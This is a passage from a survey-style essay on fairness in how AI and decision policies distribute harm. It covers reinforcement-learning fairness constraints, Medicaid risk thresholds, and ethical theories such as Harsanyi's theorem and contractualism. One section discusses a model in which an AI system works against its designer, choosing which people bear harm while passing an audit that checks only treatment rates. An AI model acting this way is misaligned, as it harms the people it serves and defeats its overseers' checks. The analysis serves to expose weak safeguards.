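With Wasserstein distance, the worst-off patient gained 2.31 QALYs and the best-off patient lost nothing. With KL divergence, the strongest penalty reduced the gap from 1.83 QALYs to 0.25, but each of the three patients lost between 2.8 and 4.3 QALYs. In the other two risk groups, the same penalty helped the worst-off patient but harmed the best-off patient.

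Chen and Marrero blame the KL version's poor results on its distance measure, which can become infinite when two patients' predicted outcomes don't overlap. Training then requires a cap on the size of each adjustment, and the cap also blocks useful changes. But the KL version did worse than ordinary training even with its penalty set to zero, so the choice of distance can't be the only cause. All the outcomes come from simulated patients.

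### Fair at every step, unfair over time

A policy can treat groups equally at each step and very unequally overall. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires parity at each step, for example by making a decision equally likely for both groups. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, show how this can fail, using a bank that receives loan applications from two groups:

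| | Blue applicants approved | Red applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 |
| Second step | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

At each step, the bank approves both groups at the same rate, 0 percent at the first step and 100 percent at the second. But overall, it approves 99 percent of blue applicants and 1 percent of red ones, because most red applicants applied at the first step and most blue applicants at the second. Harm can be uneven in the same way. If a faulty update makes a chatbot dangerous for a week when most of its users come from one group, that group bears most of the harm, even if every user faces the same risk that week.

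Xu and colleagues therefore add up approvals and applications over time before dividing one by the other. This makes training harder, because the difference between two such ratios is not a sum of per-step values, as ordinary constrained methods require. They derive a way to train on this difference, and in their experiments it consistently produced the smallest gap of the methods compared while keeping rewards high.

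A group limit is simpler to apply over time. Requiring a group's total expected harm divided by its total expected use to be at most *d* is the same as requiring

E[total harm − *d* × total use] ≤ 0

This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so existing methods can handle it.

Decisions can also change people's circumstances. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 1 point and defaulting lowers it by 2. A borrower with a 50 percent chance of repaying then loses half a point on average. If a rule requiring equal approval rates makes a bank lend to many such people, it may lower the scores of the group it is meant to help. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys methods that account for such effects, many of them using reinforcement learning.

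### The price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study what such rules cost a lender. They define the price of fairness as the largest value, over all possible cases, of

1 − (utility of the best fair policy ÷ utility of the best policy)

For the two groups with limits of 0.05, this fraction is 1 − 0.055/0.10, or 45 percent. Jabbari and Wang's fairness rule instead limits the difference between the groups' average credit scores after the lender's decisions.

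They prove that over one round of decisions, the price can approach 100 percent as the permitted difference approaches zero, even if the two groups are nearly identical. Suppose, for example, that 1 percent of group A have good credit and nobody else in either group is likely to repay. Lending to that 1 percent brings in all the bank's profit but also raises group A's average score. If the gap between the groups' average scores may not grow at all, the bank must refuse them and lose its entire profit, while group B gains nothing.

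Over many rounds, fairness can cost a lender almost nothing. Jabbari and Wang analyse a policy that lends to people whose scores should rise on average, even if lending to them loses money at first. The borrowers' scores eventually reach the maximum, and the later profits outweigh the early losses. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

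The proof depends on strong assumptions. In one version, the people who receive loans must already be very unlikely to default, and the risk of default must fall by at least two thirds each time their score rises. The policy also never lends to people whose scores would fall on average, so the permitted gap must be large enough to allow for their exclusion. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that limiting the gap between averages doesn't ensure fairness to individuals.

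Later profits also repay the lender's losses, not the borrowers'. Someone who defaults in an early round may never recover, and if the harm is a death or a serious injury, later improvements can't compensate the victim. So the result is better evidence that fairness can be affordable than that temporary harm is acceptable.

### Thresholds for Medicaid patients

In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of group threshold on real patient records. Medicaid is American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The records came from the researchers' employer, Waymark, whose care teams decide each week whom to contact, whether to phone or visit, and when to follow up.

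The method first estimates the probability of an adverse event, such as a medical emergency, in each patient's situation at a given time. It treats situations below a threshold as safe and learns which action to recommend only from those. The thresholds can differ by group:

- With equal coverage, each group's threshold is set so that about 90 percent of its situations count as safe.
- With capped harm, each group's threshold is as high as possible while the harm rate among its safe situations stays within 2 percentage points of the overall rate under a single threshold.

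For groups defined by race, the results were:

| Thresholds | Situations counted as safe | Harm rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 87.5% to 88.1% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Capped harm | 99.6% to 99.7% | 1.6% to 1.8% |

The capped-harm version had the higher harm rate. If the overall rate was about 1.1 percent, the cap was about 3.1 percent, well above the harm rate in any group. The cap therefore probably had almost no effect, and the method counted nearly every situation as safe. Changing the setting for the single threshold did not change the results either. A tighter cap would have been a better test of group limits.

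By comparison, equal coverage excluded about an eighth of situations, in which the harm rate was roughly 5 to 7 percent. Excluding them makes the remaining group look safer, but the patients in the excluded situations may need help most. If the system makes no recommendation for them, their safety depends on what the care team does instead.

Equal coverage can also treat similar people differently. If one group is sicker, counting 90 percent of its situations as safe may require a risk threshold of 8 percent, compared with 4 percent in a healthier group. A patient with a 6 percent risk would then count as safe in the sicker group and unsafe in the healthier one. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general form of this conflict, in which thresholds that equalise acceptance rates between groups can separate people who are otherwise alike.

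Neither version measurably improved overall results. The estimated value of the policy was about −0.166 for both versions, for a single threshold, and for imitating past decisions. Basu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because adverse events are rare and their estimate uses deliberately simple information about patients.

Estimated returns differed between groups even though coverage was equal. They were −0.123 for Black patients, −0.127 for White patients, −0.199 for Hispanic patients and −0.206 for patients of other races, where lower numbers mean more harm. The 95 percent confidence intervals for Black patients and patients of other races don't overlap. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025), a companion study that used a single threshold, also found differences, including worse returns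 for men than for women.

Basu and colleagues use the single overall threshold for any group with fewer than 200 cases in the data used to set the thresholds, because thresholds based on little data are unstable. By their formula, a group's true coverage could be almost 10 percentage points below the target with 200 cases and about 19 points below with 50.

The rule has a statistical basis, but it removes separate protection from the smallest groups. These groups also have the least influence on the overall threshold, because larger groups supply most of the data. If the model underestimates a small group's risk, the overall threshold will count dangerous situations as safe, and the method will not correct the error. Even 200 cases are very few for setting a limit on harm, because at a harm rate of 1.7 percent they would include only three or four adverse events. A developer could instead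 use a more cautious threshold for small groups or combine them with similar ones, though this would somewhat reduce coverage or precision.

The study also used only past records. Its harm rates describe what happened under the care patients received, so they don't show how many people the new recommendations would harm.

### Who is harmed within a group

Even a well-measured group limit covers only the group's average, so harm can concentrate inside the group. Suppose that in the two-group example, harm to a tenth of the small group brings 3 units of reward per unit of harm instead of 2. With a limit of 0.05 for the whole small group, the best policy exposes everyone in that tenth to a 50 percent risk of harm and harms nobody else in the group. The group's average harm is then exactly 0.05. The limit has reduced the share of all users facing a 50 percent risk from 10 percent to 1 percent,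 without reducing the risk for those who still face it.

Chen and Marrero's simulation shows a similar spread in outcomes. Without a penalty, the best-off and worst-off patients in the high-risk group differed by 2.72 QALYs. Cimpean and colleagues simulated hiring and fraud detection and found that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals don't necessarily imply each other.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study the problem in a model where an AI system may be working against its designer. A treatment helps some people and harms others. The designer knows each group's average success rate and fixes the share of the group to treat, and the AI then chooses which individuals receive the treatment. Each person the treatment helps adds 1 to the designer's payoff, and each person it harms subtracts 1.

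In one example, a treatment would help 4/9 of a group and harm the rest, and the designer allows the AI to treat 4/9 of the group. In a group of 900 people, 400 would benefit, 500 would be harmed, and the AI treats 400. If the AI shares the designer's goal and can identify who would benefit, it treats those 400, for a payoff of +4/9 per person in the group. If it has the opposite goal, it treats 400 of the 500 who would be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Both systems treat the same number of people, so an auditor who checked only the treatment rate could not tell them apart.

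Changing the treatment rate doesn't improve this trade-off. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI has unlimited information, among the best available designs, gaining one unit in the best case means losing one unit in the worst case. They therefore warn against relying on treatment-rate limits alone.

These limits are weaker than limits on harm. A harm limit of 5 percent would rule out the hostile system's choice, if somebody measured the harm. But even a harm limit lets the system choose which individuals bear the permitted harm.

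Fudenberg and Liang suggest restricting the AI's information about people. Suppose the designer provides only data that cannot identify a set of people with a success rate below one third, and lets the AI treat one sixth of the group. In the worst case, a third of the people treated still benefit, so the payoff is −1/18 instead of −4/9. In the best case, the payoff is 1/6 instead of 4/9, because the AI treats fewer people it could have helped.

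## Whether distribution matters when the total is the same

Group limits, tail limits and robust objectives all give up some reward, and sometimes accept more total harm, to keep harm from falling too heavily on a few people. That sacrifice needs a justification. Policies A to D each cause 100 expected harms a year among a million users, so any reason to prefer one must come from how it distributes harm.

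### The case for counting only the total

Counting only the total treats everyone's harm as equally important. The same injury is no worse for a user under policy B than under policy A, so it is hard to see why 100 such injuries should be worse under B.

A developer who treats distribution as more than a tie-breaker will sometimes accept more victims. Suppose options A and B each have 100 expected victims a year, and the developer prefers A because it distributes the harm better. The developer must then also prefer some version of A with slightly more expected victims, perhaps 101, to B. Choosing that version would harm one more person a year, on average, for the sake of a better distribution.

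The economist John Harsanyi gave this view a mathematical basis. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the adding-up of individual utilities from a few general principles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem using these premises:

- Expected utility: each outcome has a number, its utility, and a prospect is better if its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher. This applies to what is good for each person and to what is good overall.
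- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
- Impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

A case with two people, Ann and Bob, shows how the premises work together. Let *a* be how bad it is overall if only Ann comes to harm, *b* if only Bob does, and *x* if both do. If a coin toss decides whether both come to harm or neither does, the expected badness is *x*/2. If the coin decides which one of them comes to harm, it is *a*/2 + *b*/2. Ann's risk is one half in both cases, and so is Bob's, so by ex ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good. Therefore

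*x*/2 = *a*/2 + *b*/2, which means *x* = *a* + *b*

If we are impartial, *a* equals *b*, so harming both people is twice as bad as harming one. By the same reasoning, harming *n* people equally is *n* times as bad as harming one. Then only the expected number of victims matters, so policies A to D are equally bad.

Harsanyi also asked what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Under each of the four policies, this observer would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 and would have no reason to prefer one over another. But real users don't have an equal chance of being in each position. A member of B's exposed group faces a risk of 1 in 100, and other users' low risk doesn't help that person.

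The theorem adds up utilities, which may differ from amounts of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with the economist Amartya Sen that the theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. If utility is the square root of well-being, a harm that removes 9 points of well-being lowers utility by 3 for someone who starts with 9 points, but by only about 0.46 for someone who starts with 100. Adding up these utilities gives priority to people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. A harm budget that multiplies severity by probability, without considering how well off the victims are, would undercount harm to people who are poor or ill.

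Utilitarians need a further premise to rule out this version, namely that a gamble is as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. This would make a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it as good as keeping what you have, which seems implausible at first. Even without the premise, policies A to D remain equally bad if all users start equally well off.

Harsanyi's model also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call rather restrictive. A developer may put every user's risk at 1 in 10,000 while a user with a severe allergy puts their own at 1 in 100. Whether a policy is better for everyone then depends on whose estimates are used.

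### Fair chances

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's premises leave no room for fairness in how a decision is made. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person outright or toss a coin. Since the outcome is equally good whoever gets it, the coin toss is just as good as the outright gift under expected utility theory. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

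The same applies to burdens. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that drawing lots would have been the fairest way to choose the victims. A developer running policy D could likewise replace its 100 known victims with 100 people chosen by lottery. Exactly 100 people would still be harmed, so nothing would improve on Harsanyi's premises, but the lottery would be fairer on Diamond's view.

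Harsanyi replied that if a coin toss makes a choice fairer, the same reasoning should apply after the coin lands, so the government would have to ignore the result and keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal answered that the loser of the first toss has had a fair chance and no longer has an equal claim.

Another of Epstein and Segal's examples shows a drawback of this answer. Two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The best plan in advance is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, a planner who judged the situation afresh would give all the money to the loser. Epstein and Segal's planner keeps to the original plan, so the loser gets less help because they once had a chance of winning.

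Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If chance determines who is born with a rare disease, perhaps the patients whom a chatbot endangers have already had their fair chance. Epstein and Segal accept that a second lottery may add nothing after a natural one, but their model does not determine the point from which people's chances should be counted. B may be a fair policy if we count from before birth, but if we count from when the developer chooses the policy, the exposed users never had the same chance as everyone else. The later starting point seems more relevant to the developer, who is responsible for the policy but not for the disease.

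Utilitarians can also count unfair treatment as a harm in itself. If being singled out is a tenth as bad as the injury, D's total rises from 100 to 110, and the lottery is better because it causes less total harm. A cost model that scores only the content of a chatbot's answers would miss this extra harm. The reply also makes the theorem much less informative, since almost any view about distribution could be restated as a view about additional harms.

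Epstein and Segal instead drop the requirement that society's ranking follow expected utility, while keeping it for individuals. One of their examples, up to a constant factor, is

social welfare = mean² − *K* × variance

where the mean and variance are those of people's expected utilities. Let a person's expected utility be 1 minus their risk of harm, and let *K* be one third. With two people, one certain victim gives a welfare of 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, and a coin toss between the two gives 1/4. But a risk of 59 percent for each person gives 0.168, slightly more than 1/6. The rule would therefore accept 1.18 expected victims to avoid one certain victim.

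The same family of functions gives a much weaker preference in a large population. With a million users, it ranks A and C first, then B, then D. Even under the strongest version, replacing D with A would justify only about 0.00005 more expected victims a year. Diamond's example supports some preference for equal chances, but it doesn't establish how many additional victims would be too many.

### A penalty for disproportionate harm

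Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, argue that adding up everyone's expected harm can give the wrong answer. They compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If all the victims come from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, most people would judge the policy quite differently than if the victims were random.

The example is persuasive, but it involves more than distribution. Harm to a group that already suffers discrimination may deepen its disadvantage and make its members feel that their lives count for less. A utilitarian would add these effects to the total, so the two policies would no longer cause equal harm. Beckers and colleagues also mention a new freeway that harms a racially integrated, middle-class neighbourhood. This is a better test of whether concentration matters by itself, and the intuition that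 it does is probably weaker there.

Their proposed rule starts with the sum of everyone's expected harm. It then adds a penalty α if, for any group on a list,

average harm in the group − average harm in the whole population > β

If α is 50, a policy with 149 expected victims that harms no group disproportionately is better than one with 100 expected victims that does. If α is large enough, avoiding disproportionate harm always comes first.

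Someone has to draw up the list beforehand. If B's exposed users are people with a rare disease and the list covers only race and sex, B may receive no penalty. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people. Since that includes each person as a group of one, the penalty would apply whenever anyone's risk was more than β above the average. D would receive it for any β below 0.9999, B only for a β below 0.0099, and A and C never. But the rule would need an estimate of every individual's risk, which is difficult to measure.

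The penalty is also the same size however badly a group fares. Suppose β is 0.02 and a developer has two options. One causes 100 expected harms, and a listed group's average is 0.5 above the population's. The other causes 101, and the worst group's average is only 0.03 above. Both differences exceed β, so both options receive the penalty α, and the rule selects the first because it causes one fewer expected harm. As Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, once every policy harms some identifiable group, the rule returns to comparing sums. Adding groups to the list makes this more likely, so a longer list can leave each group with less protection. A penalty that grew with the difference would avoid the problem.

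Like harm parity, the comparison with the average permits levelling down. A developer can escape the penalty by harming everyone else until the listed group is no worse off than average, and the rule ranks this as better whenever α is larger than the number of extra victims.

Beckers and colleagues present the rule as a brief sketch, and distribution may still matter despite these flaws. But the flaws show that much more work is needed to turn an intuition about two policies with equal totals into a workable rule for policies with different totals.

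### How people perceive small risks

Unequal risks may also seem better or worse than they are because people misjudge probabilities. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, study a well-known pattern in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They replace each person's risk *p* with a perceived risk *w*(*p*) and add up the results. A common formula, with its elevation parameter set to 1 and its curvature parameter to one half, is

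*w*(*p*) = exp(−√(−ln *p*))

It makes a risk of 1 in 10,000 feel like nearly 5 percent, while certain harm remains certain. Applied to policies with 100 expected harms, it gives:

| Policy | People at risk | Risk for each | Perceived risk for each | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 4.8% | About 48,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 1% | 11.7% | About 1,170 |
| D | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
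| Lowest perceived harm | 128 | 78% | 61% | About 78 |

C scores the same as A because each user faces the same risk in both. Overweighting small probabilities therefore heavily penalizes spreading risk. It makes A seem 480 times as harmful as D, the reverse of what Diamond's concern for fair chances would suggest.

Heidari and colleagues prove that, for one expected harm, this formula gives the lowest perceived total when two people each face a risk of one half, rather than when one person is certain to be harmed. With more expected harm, the best policy still exposes only a limited number of people, almost all of them to the same substantial risk.

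They find similar patterns in real policies. American men once spent the years from 18 to 26 not knowing whether the army would draft them. A later system drafted 20-year-olds first and reduced the risk each year after that. The army needed the same number of recruits, but the new system concentrated the uncertainty in a shorter period.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore small risks. Beckers and colleagues note that drivers usually treat the chance of a fatal accident as zero, perhaps because they have never had one. People who read about a frightening new danger tend to overweight it. If users treated a 1 in 10,000 risk as zero, A's perceived harm would fall from 48,000 to zero, and A would look far better than D. The ranking could reverse depending on whether users learned about a chatbot's failures from their own uneventful conversations or from the news.

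Beckers and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle posed by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying, the expected number of deaths is five. That seems acceptable when they are driving to buy headache medicine, but terrible when poisonous gas threatens a city. Their explanation is that people round the familiar risk down to zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar one.

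Explaining a preference in this way does not justify it. Heidari and colleagues call their work purely interpretive and take no side on whether governments should act on misperceptions. Acting on misperceptions can lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose significantly. A developer who chose D over A because of the table above would subject 100 people to certain harm in order to lower a figure that reflects only people's perceptions.

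Worry, on the other hand, is a real harm. If a million users knew about their risk under A and lost sleep over it, that harm would belong in the total and could justify exposing fewer people. A developer would need to measure the worry, though, because the weighting formula doesn't show whether users know about the risk.

### Equal risks or fewer catastrophes

Some people care both about how many die at once and about who bears the risk. Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that these concerns conflict if both must be expressed as a preference about the number of deaths.

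The earlier two-person example is enough to show why. One certain death and two independent one-half risks have the same expected number of deaths, but with the independent risks nobody dies with probability 1/4, one person with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4. Let the first death have a badness of 1 and the second add *s*. The certain death then scores 1, and the independent risks score

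1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × (1 + *s*) = 3/4 + *s*/4

This is less than 1 only if *s* is less than 1. Someone who prefers the independent risks because they are more equal must therefore treat the second death as less bad than the first. But a person who wants to avoid catastrophes treats the second death as worse, and so must prefer the certain death.

Preferring the equal risks thus means accepting more spread in the number of deaths. If the two people's independent risks are *p* and *q*, the probability that both die is *p* × *q*, which is largest for a fixed sum when the risks are equal.

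Tossing a coin to pick one victim avoids the conflict. But a score based only on the number of deaths would be the same if the victim were chosen by name. Developers also rarely have the option of a coin toss, because software failures may harm users independently or all together, but they don't normally stop after a fixed number of victims unless somebody decides who those victims will be.

The table applies three possible scores to policies A, C and D, scaled so that D always scores 100. Higher scores are worse.

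| Badness of *n* harms in a year | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm counts equally: *n* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each further harm counts less: 10 × √*n* | 99.9 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Each further harm counts more: *n*²/100 | 101 | 100,000 | 100 |

If each additional harm counts less than the one before, A is slightly better than D, as a concern for equal risk requires. But C is by far the best of the three, even though it distributes risk no more equally than A and could harm 100,000 people at once. Favoring options with a wider spread in the number of victims is therefore a poor way to express a concern for equality.

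If each additional harm counts more than the last, D is best and C is a thousand times worse. A is only 1 percent worse than D, because independent risks largely even out among a million people. Keeney's conflict between equal risk and avoiding catastrophe is sharp with two people but almost disappears between A and D, so someone who cares about both can choose A with little loss. Choosing between C and D is harder, because C gives everyone the same risk but could end in disaster, while D has a predictable total but makes some people certain to be harmed.

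Aversion to catastrophe can also increase expected harm. By the score in the last row, a developer should accept about 3,160 expected harms a year, spread independently over all users, to avoid C's 100. Every user's risk would be about 32 times as high, which violates ex ante Pareto. C may be worse than its expected total suggests, for example if 100,000 injuries at once would overwhelm hospitals, but the total should then include the further harm this causes.

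The survey in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* suggests that most people lean towards avoiding catastrophe. A majority preferred the certain loss of one life among *N* people to independent risks of 1/*N* each. Because the victim was unidentified, everyone could have had the same risk in both cases. The result is evidence that people dislike uncertainty about the number of deaths, but not that they would sacrifice a known person to avoid it.

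An evaluation can score the two concerns separately. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* includes the number of deaths, the fairness of the risks and the fairness of the resulting deaths in one model. Somebody must still decide how much each one counts, and not every principle of fairness can be satisfied at once. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* identifies which of six plausible principles are compatible in a society of just two people.

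## Risks people face and harms they suffer

Equity scores and welfare functions rank policies by combining everyone's prospects in one calculation. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, considers each person's complaints separately. It holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of how it affects them personally. To choose between two principles, we find the strongest individual complaint against each and pick the principle whose strongest complaint is weaker.

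In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker, Jones, has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Stopping them would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes and upset millions of viewers. The viewers' combined annoyance might outweigh Jones's pain, but if we compare complaints one person at a time, no viewer's is nearly as strong as Jones's, so we should stop the shocks.

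We know what will happen to Jones, but when we know only the probabilities, a complaint could be about either the risk a person faced or the harm somebody suffers. On the ex ante view, complaints are about risk, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives a person a complaint only a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Frick (2015) defends this view in *Contractualism and social risk*, and Aaron James defends it too. On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally held and later gave up, complaints are about the harm itself.

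### Three vaccines

Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. We can produce only one vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, compares three options:

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
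| 2 | Each child has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die because of their genes, and the rest stay healthy | Certain death | Death |

On the ex ante view, vaccine 2 is best, followed by 1 and then 3. On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is best and the other two are probably equally bad, since about 1,000 children die under each and vaccine 2 is practically certain to kill someone. Frick thinks this overlooks a moral difference between knowing that someone will die, as with vaccine 2, and knowing of particular children that they will die, as with vaccine 3.

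Frick argues for vaccine 2 by starting with a single child:

1. Suppose we are choosing for one child, Ann, and care only about her interests. If a healthy life is worth 10 points, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. We should give her vaccine 2.
2. A second child in the same position creates no conflict, because vaccine 2 is also better for that child.
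3. The same is true of every further child, up to a million.
4. Whatever happens, we can therefore tell each child that we did what was in their best interest when we had to choose.

Critics dispute the third step because a fully informed guardian of a child whom vaccine 2 will fail to protect would refuse it. We don't know which children these are, but there will almost certainly be some. The critics see little value in a justification that each child would accept only out of ignorance.

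The argument also seems to permit too much. A rule that selected a few people at random for painful medical experiments, whether or not they agreed, might improve everyone's prospects before anyone was selected. Frick excludes such rules with a decomposition test, which requires each voluntary act in a multi-stage plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time of acting. Drawing the names passes the test, but experimenting on an unwilling person whose name is drawn does not. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody has to do anything further to the children it fails to protect.

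The test matters for policy D, which harms 100 known users. Choosing 100 people by lottery instead would satisfy Diamond's concern for fair chances, but it would not satisfy Frick if the developer then had to harm the people chosen.

### Everyday risks

The ex post view seems to forbid ordinary activities such as raising a speed limit, carrying out a large building project or starting an airline. Each will probably kill somebody eventually, and the view compares that death with the far smaller gain to any one person who benefits, such as a traveller who saves an hour. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes more broadly that principles which truly avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday risks.

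Defenders can reply that banning such activities would also cause deaths. Aeroplanes carry patients and medicines, so some people may die, and have a complaint, whether flying is allowed or banned. This reply works for aviation as a whole, but not for a holiday flight or a chatbot that mostly saves people a little time.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows that the ex post view's verdict can also depend on who makes the decision. In the paper's example, polluted groundwater will cause each of 40 million Californians to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that at least one person dies is 63 percent if the state uses the chemical everywhere, but only about 1 percent if Santa Barbara County uses it for its 450,000 residents.

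Suppose losing a finger is worse than a 1 percent chance of death but better than a 63 percent chance. Under the ex post view, the state then may not use the chemical but each small county may, although every resident faces the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, a company could make a forbidden software release permissible by dividing it into 100 smaller ones.

### Naming the victims

The ex ante view avoids these problems, but it strongly favours victims we can identify. In another of Frick's examples, a miner is trapped and will die unless we spend all our money on a rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives on average. But none of the 100 has a complaint as strong as the trapped miner's, so the ex ante view favours the rescue.

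It still does so when there are a million other miners and the safety work would save about 20,000 of them. Frick agrees that this goes too far and allows other moral considerations, such as people's well-being in general, to override the result. Rüger answers that defenders of the ex post view could make the same exception for vaccine 2, and doubts that contractualism is worth much if we can set it aside whenever we dislike its conclusions.

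In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) studies this conflict in public health, where saving the most people can mean passing over those at greatest risk. John argues that the ex ante view matches our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

The ex ante view also makes what is permissible depend on what people know. Rüger imagines that we have tested all the children for the gene that makes vaccine 3 useless, but a computer failure destroys the results before anyone sees them. The same 1,000 children will die, but as far as anyone can tell, each child's risk is now 1 in 1,000, so the view treats vaccine 3 like vaccine 2 and permits it. Rüger finds it implausible that a computer failure could make the vaccine acceptable.

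Another example is meant to show that the ex ante view implicitly adds up harms. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurements that reduce each occupant's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both views imply that we should save her.

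Now suppose nobody can tell who is in which box. Each hostage's expected well-being is

if one person dies: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

if 25 people are disfigured: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

On the ex ante view, we should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die. With only 19 hostages in heavy glass, the figures would be 9.500 and 9.525, and the view would require us to save that person. The two cases differ only in how many people might suffer the same injury. Rüger concludes that the view lets many small harms outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to prevent.

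Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because the number of hostages matters only through its effect on each person's chances. But when everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected harm is the total expected harm divided by the number of people. The option with the smallest total is then the best for each individual, so the ex ante view gives no more protection than a limit on the total. The two differ only when people's risks are unequal.

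### Doomed or unlucky

A series of cases, the first three by Michael Otsuka and the last by Steuwer, separates two things that Rüger's examples combine, namely whether a victim is already determined and whether anybody knows who it is. A comet is bringing a deadly disease, and the government can stop it in two ways. One costs a Florida man called Bob Johnson a leg. The other exposes 40 million Californians to a danger that takes a different form in each case:

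| Case | The danger | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition | Certain |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel selects one resident at random | Certain |
| Guns | Each resident faces a separate gun with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% |
| Gas | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone | 1 in 40 million |

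The expected number of deaths is one in every case, and as far as anyone knows, each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million. Frick's view would therefore spare Bob's leg every time. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in Dust and Wheel, because a real person will die even if we can't say who.

Steuwer uses Gas to show that two natural principles for the ex post view conflict. The first discounts the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody comes to harm. The second treats cases alike if they have the same expected number of deaths. In Gas, the first principle leaves only a trivial complaint, while the second makes Gas as bad as Wheel. To satisfy the second, we would have to add up 40 million trivial complaints, but then it is hard to explain why we shouldn't also add up the football viewers' complaints.

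Steuwer's version of the ex ante view counts objective risks instead of risks as they appear to us. In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition is already a particular person who is certain to die, and our not knowing who it is doesn't weaken that person's complaint. Bob should therefore lose his leg. In the other three cases, including Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the chance event happens, so we may spare Bob's leg.

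In support, Steuwer cites a wartime story of uncertain authenticity about bomber crews who had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under a rejected plan, half the planes would have carried extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown. The plan would have reduced deaths from three quarters of the crews to half, but doomed the men who flew. Some philosophers think the plan was objectionable because the commanders would have killed their own men. Steuwer replies that if sabotage had caused the lack of fuel, commanders who could call the planes back would be just as wrong to let them fly on.

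Steuwer argues that whether an outcome is a matter of chance depends on the level of description. A coin toss is a matter of chance at the level at which people choose and act, even if the exact force on the coin determines how it lands. This preserves the distinction between unlucky and doomed victims even if the laws of physics determine everything in advance, but somebody still has to decide how much detail a description may include before a victim counts as doomed.

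### Small risks of death

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, starts from partial aggregation, the view that many harms can together outweigh a somewhat more serious one, but no number of trivial harms, such as headaches, can outweigh a death. On this view, a million people each breaking a leg could matter more than one person breaking both.

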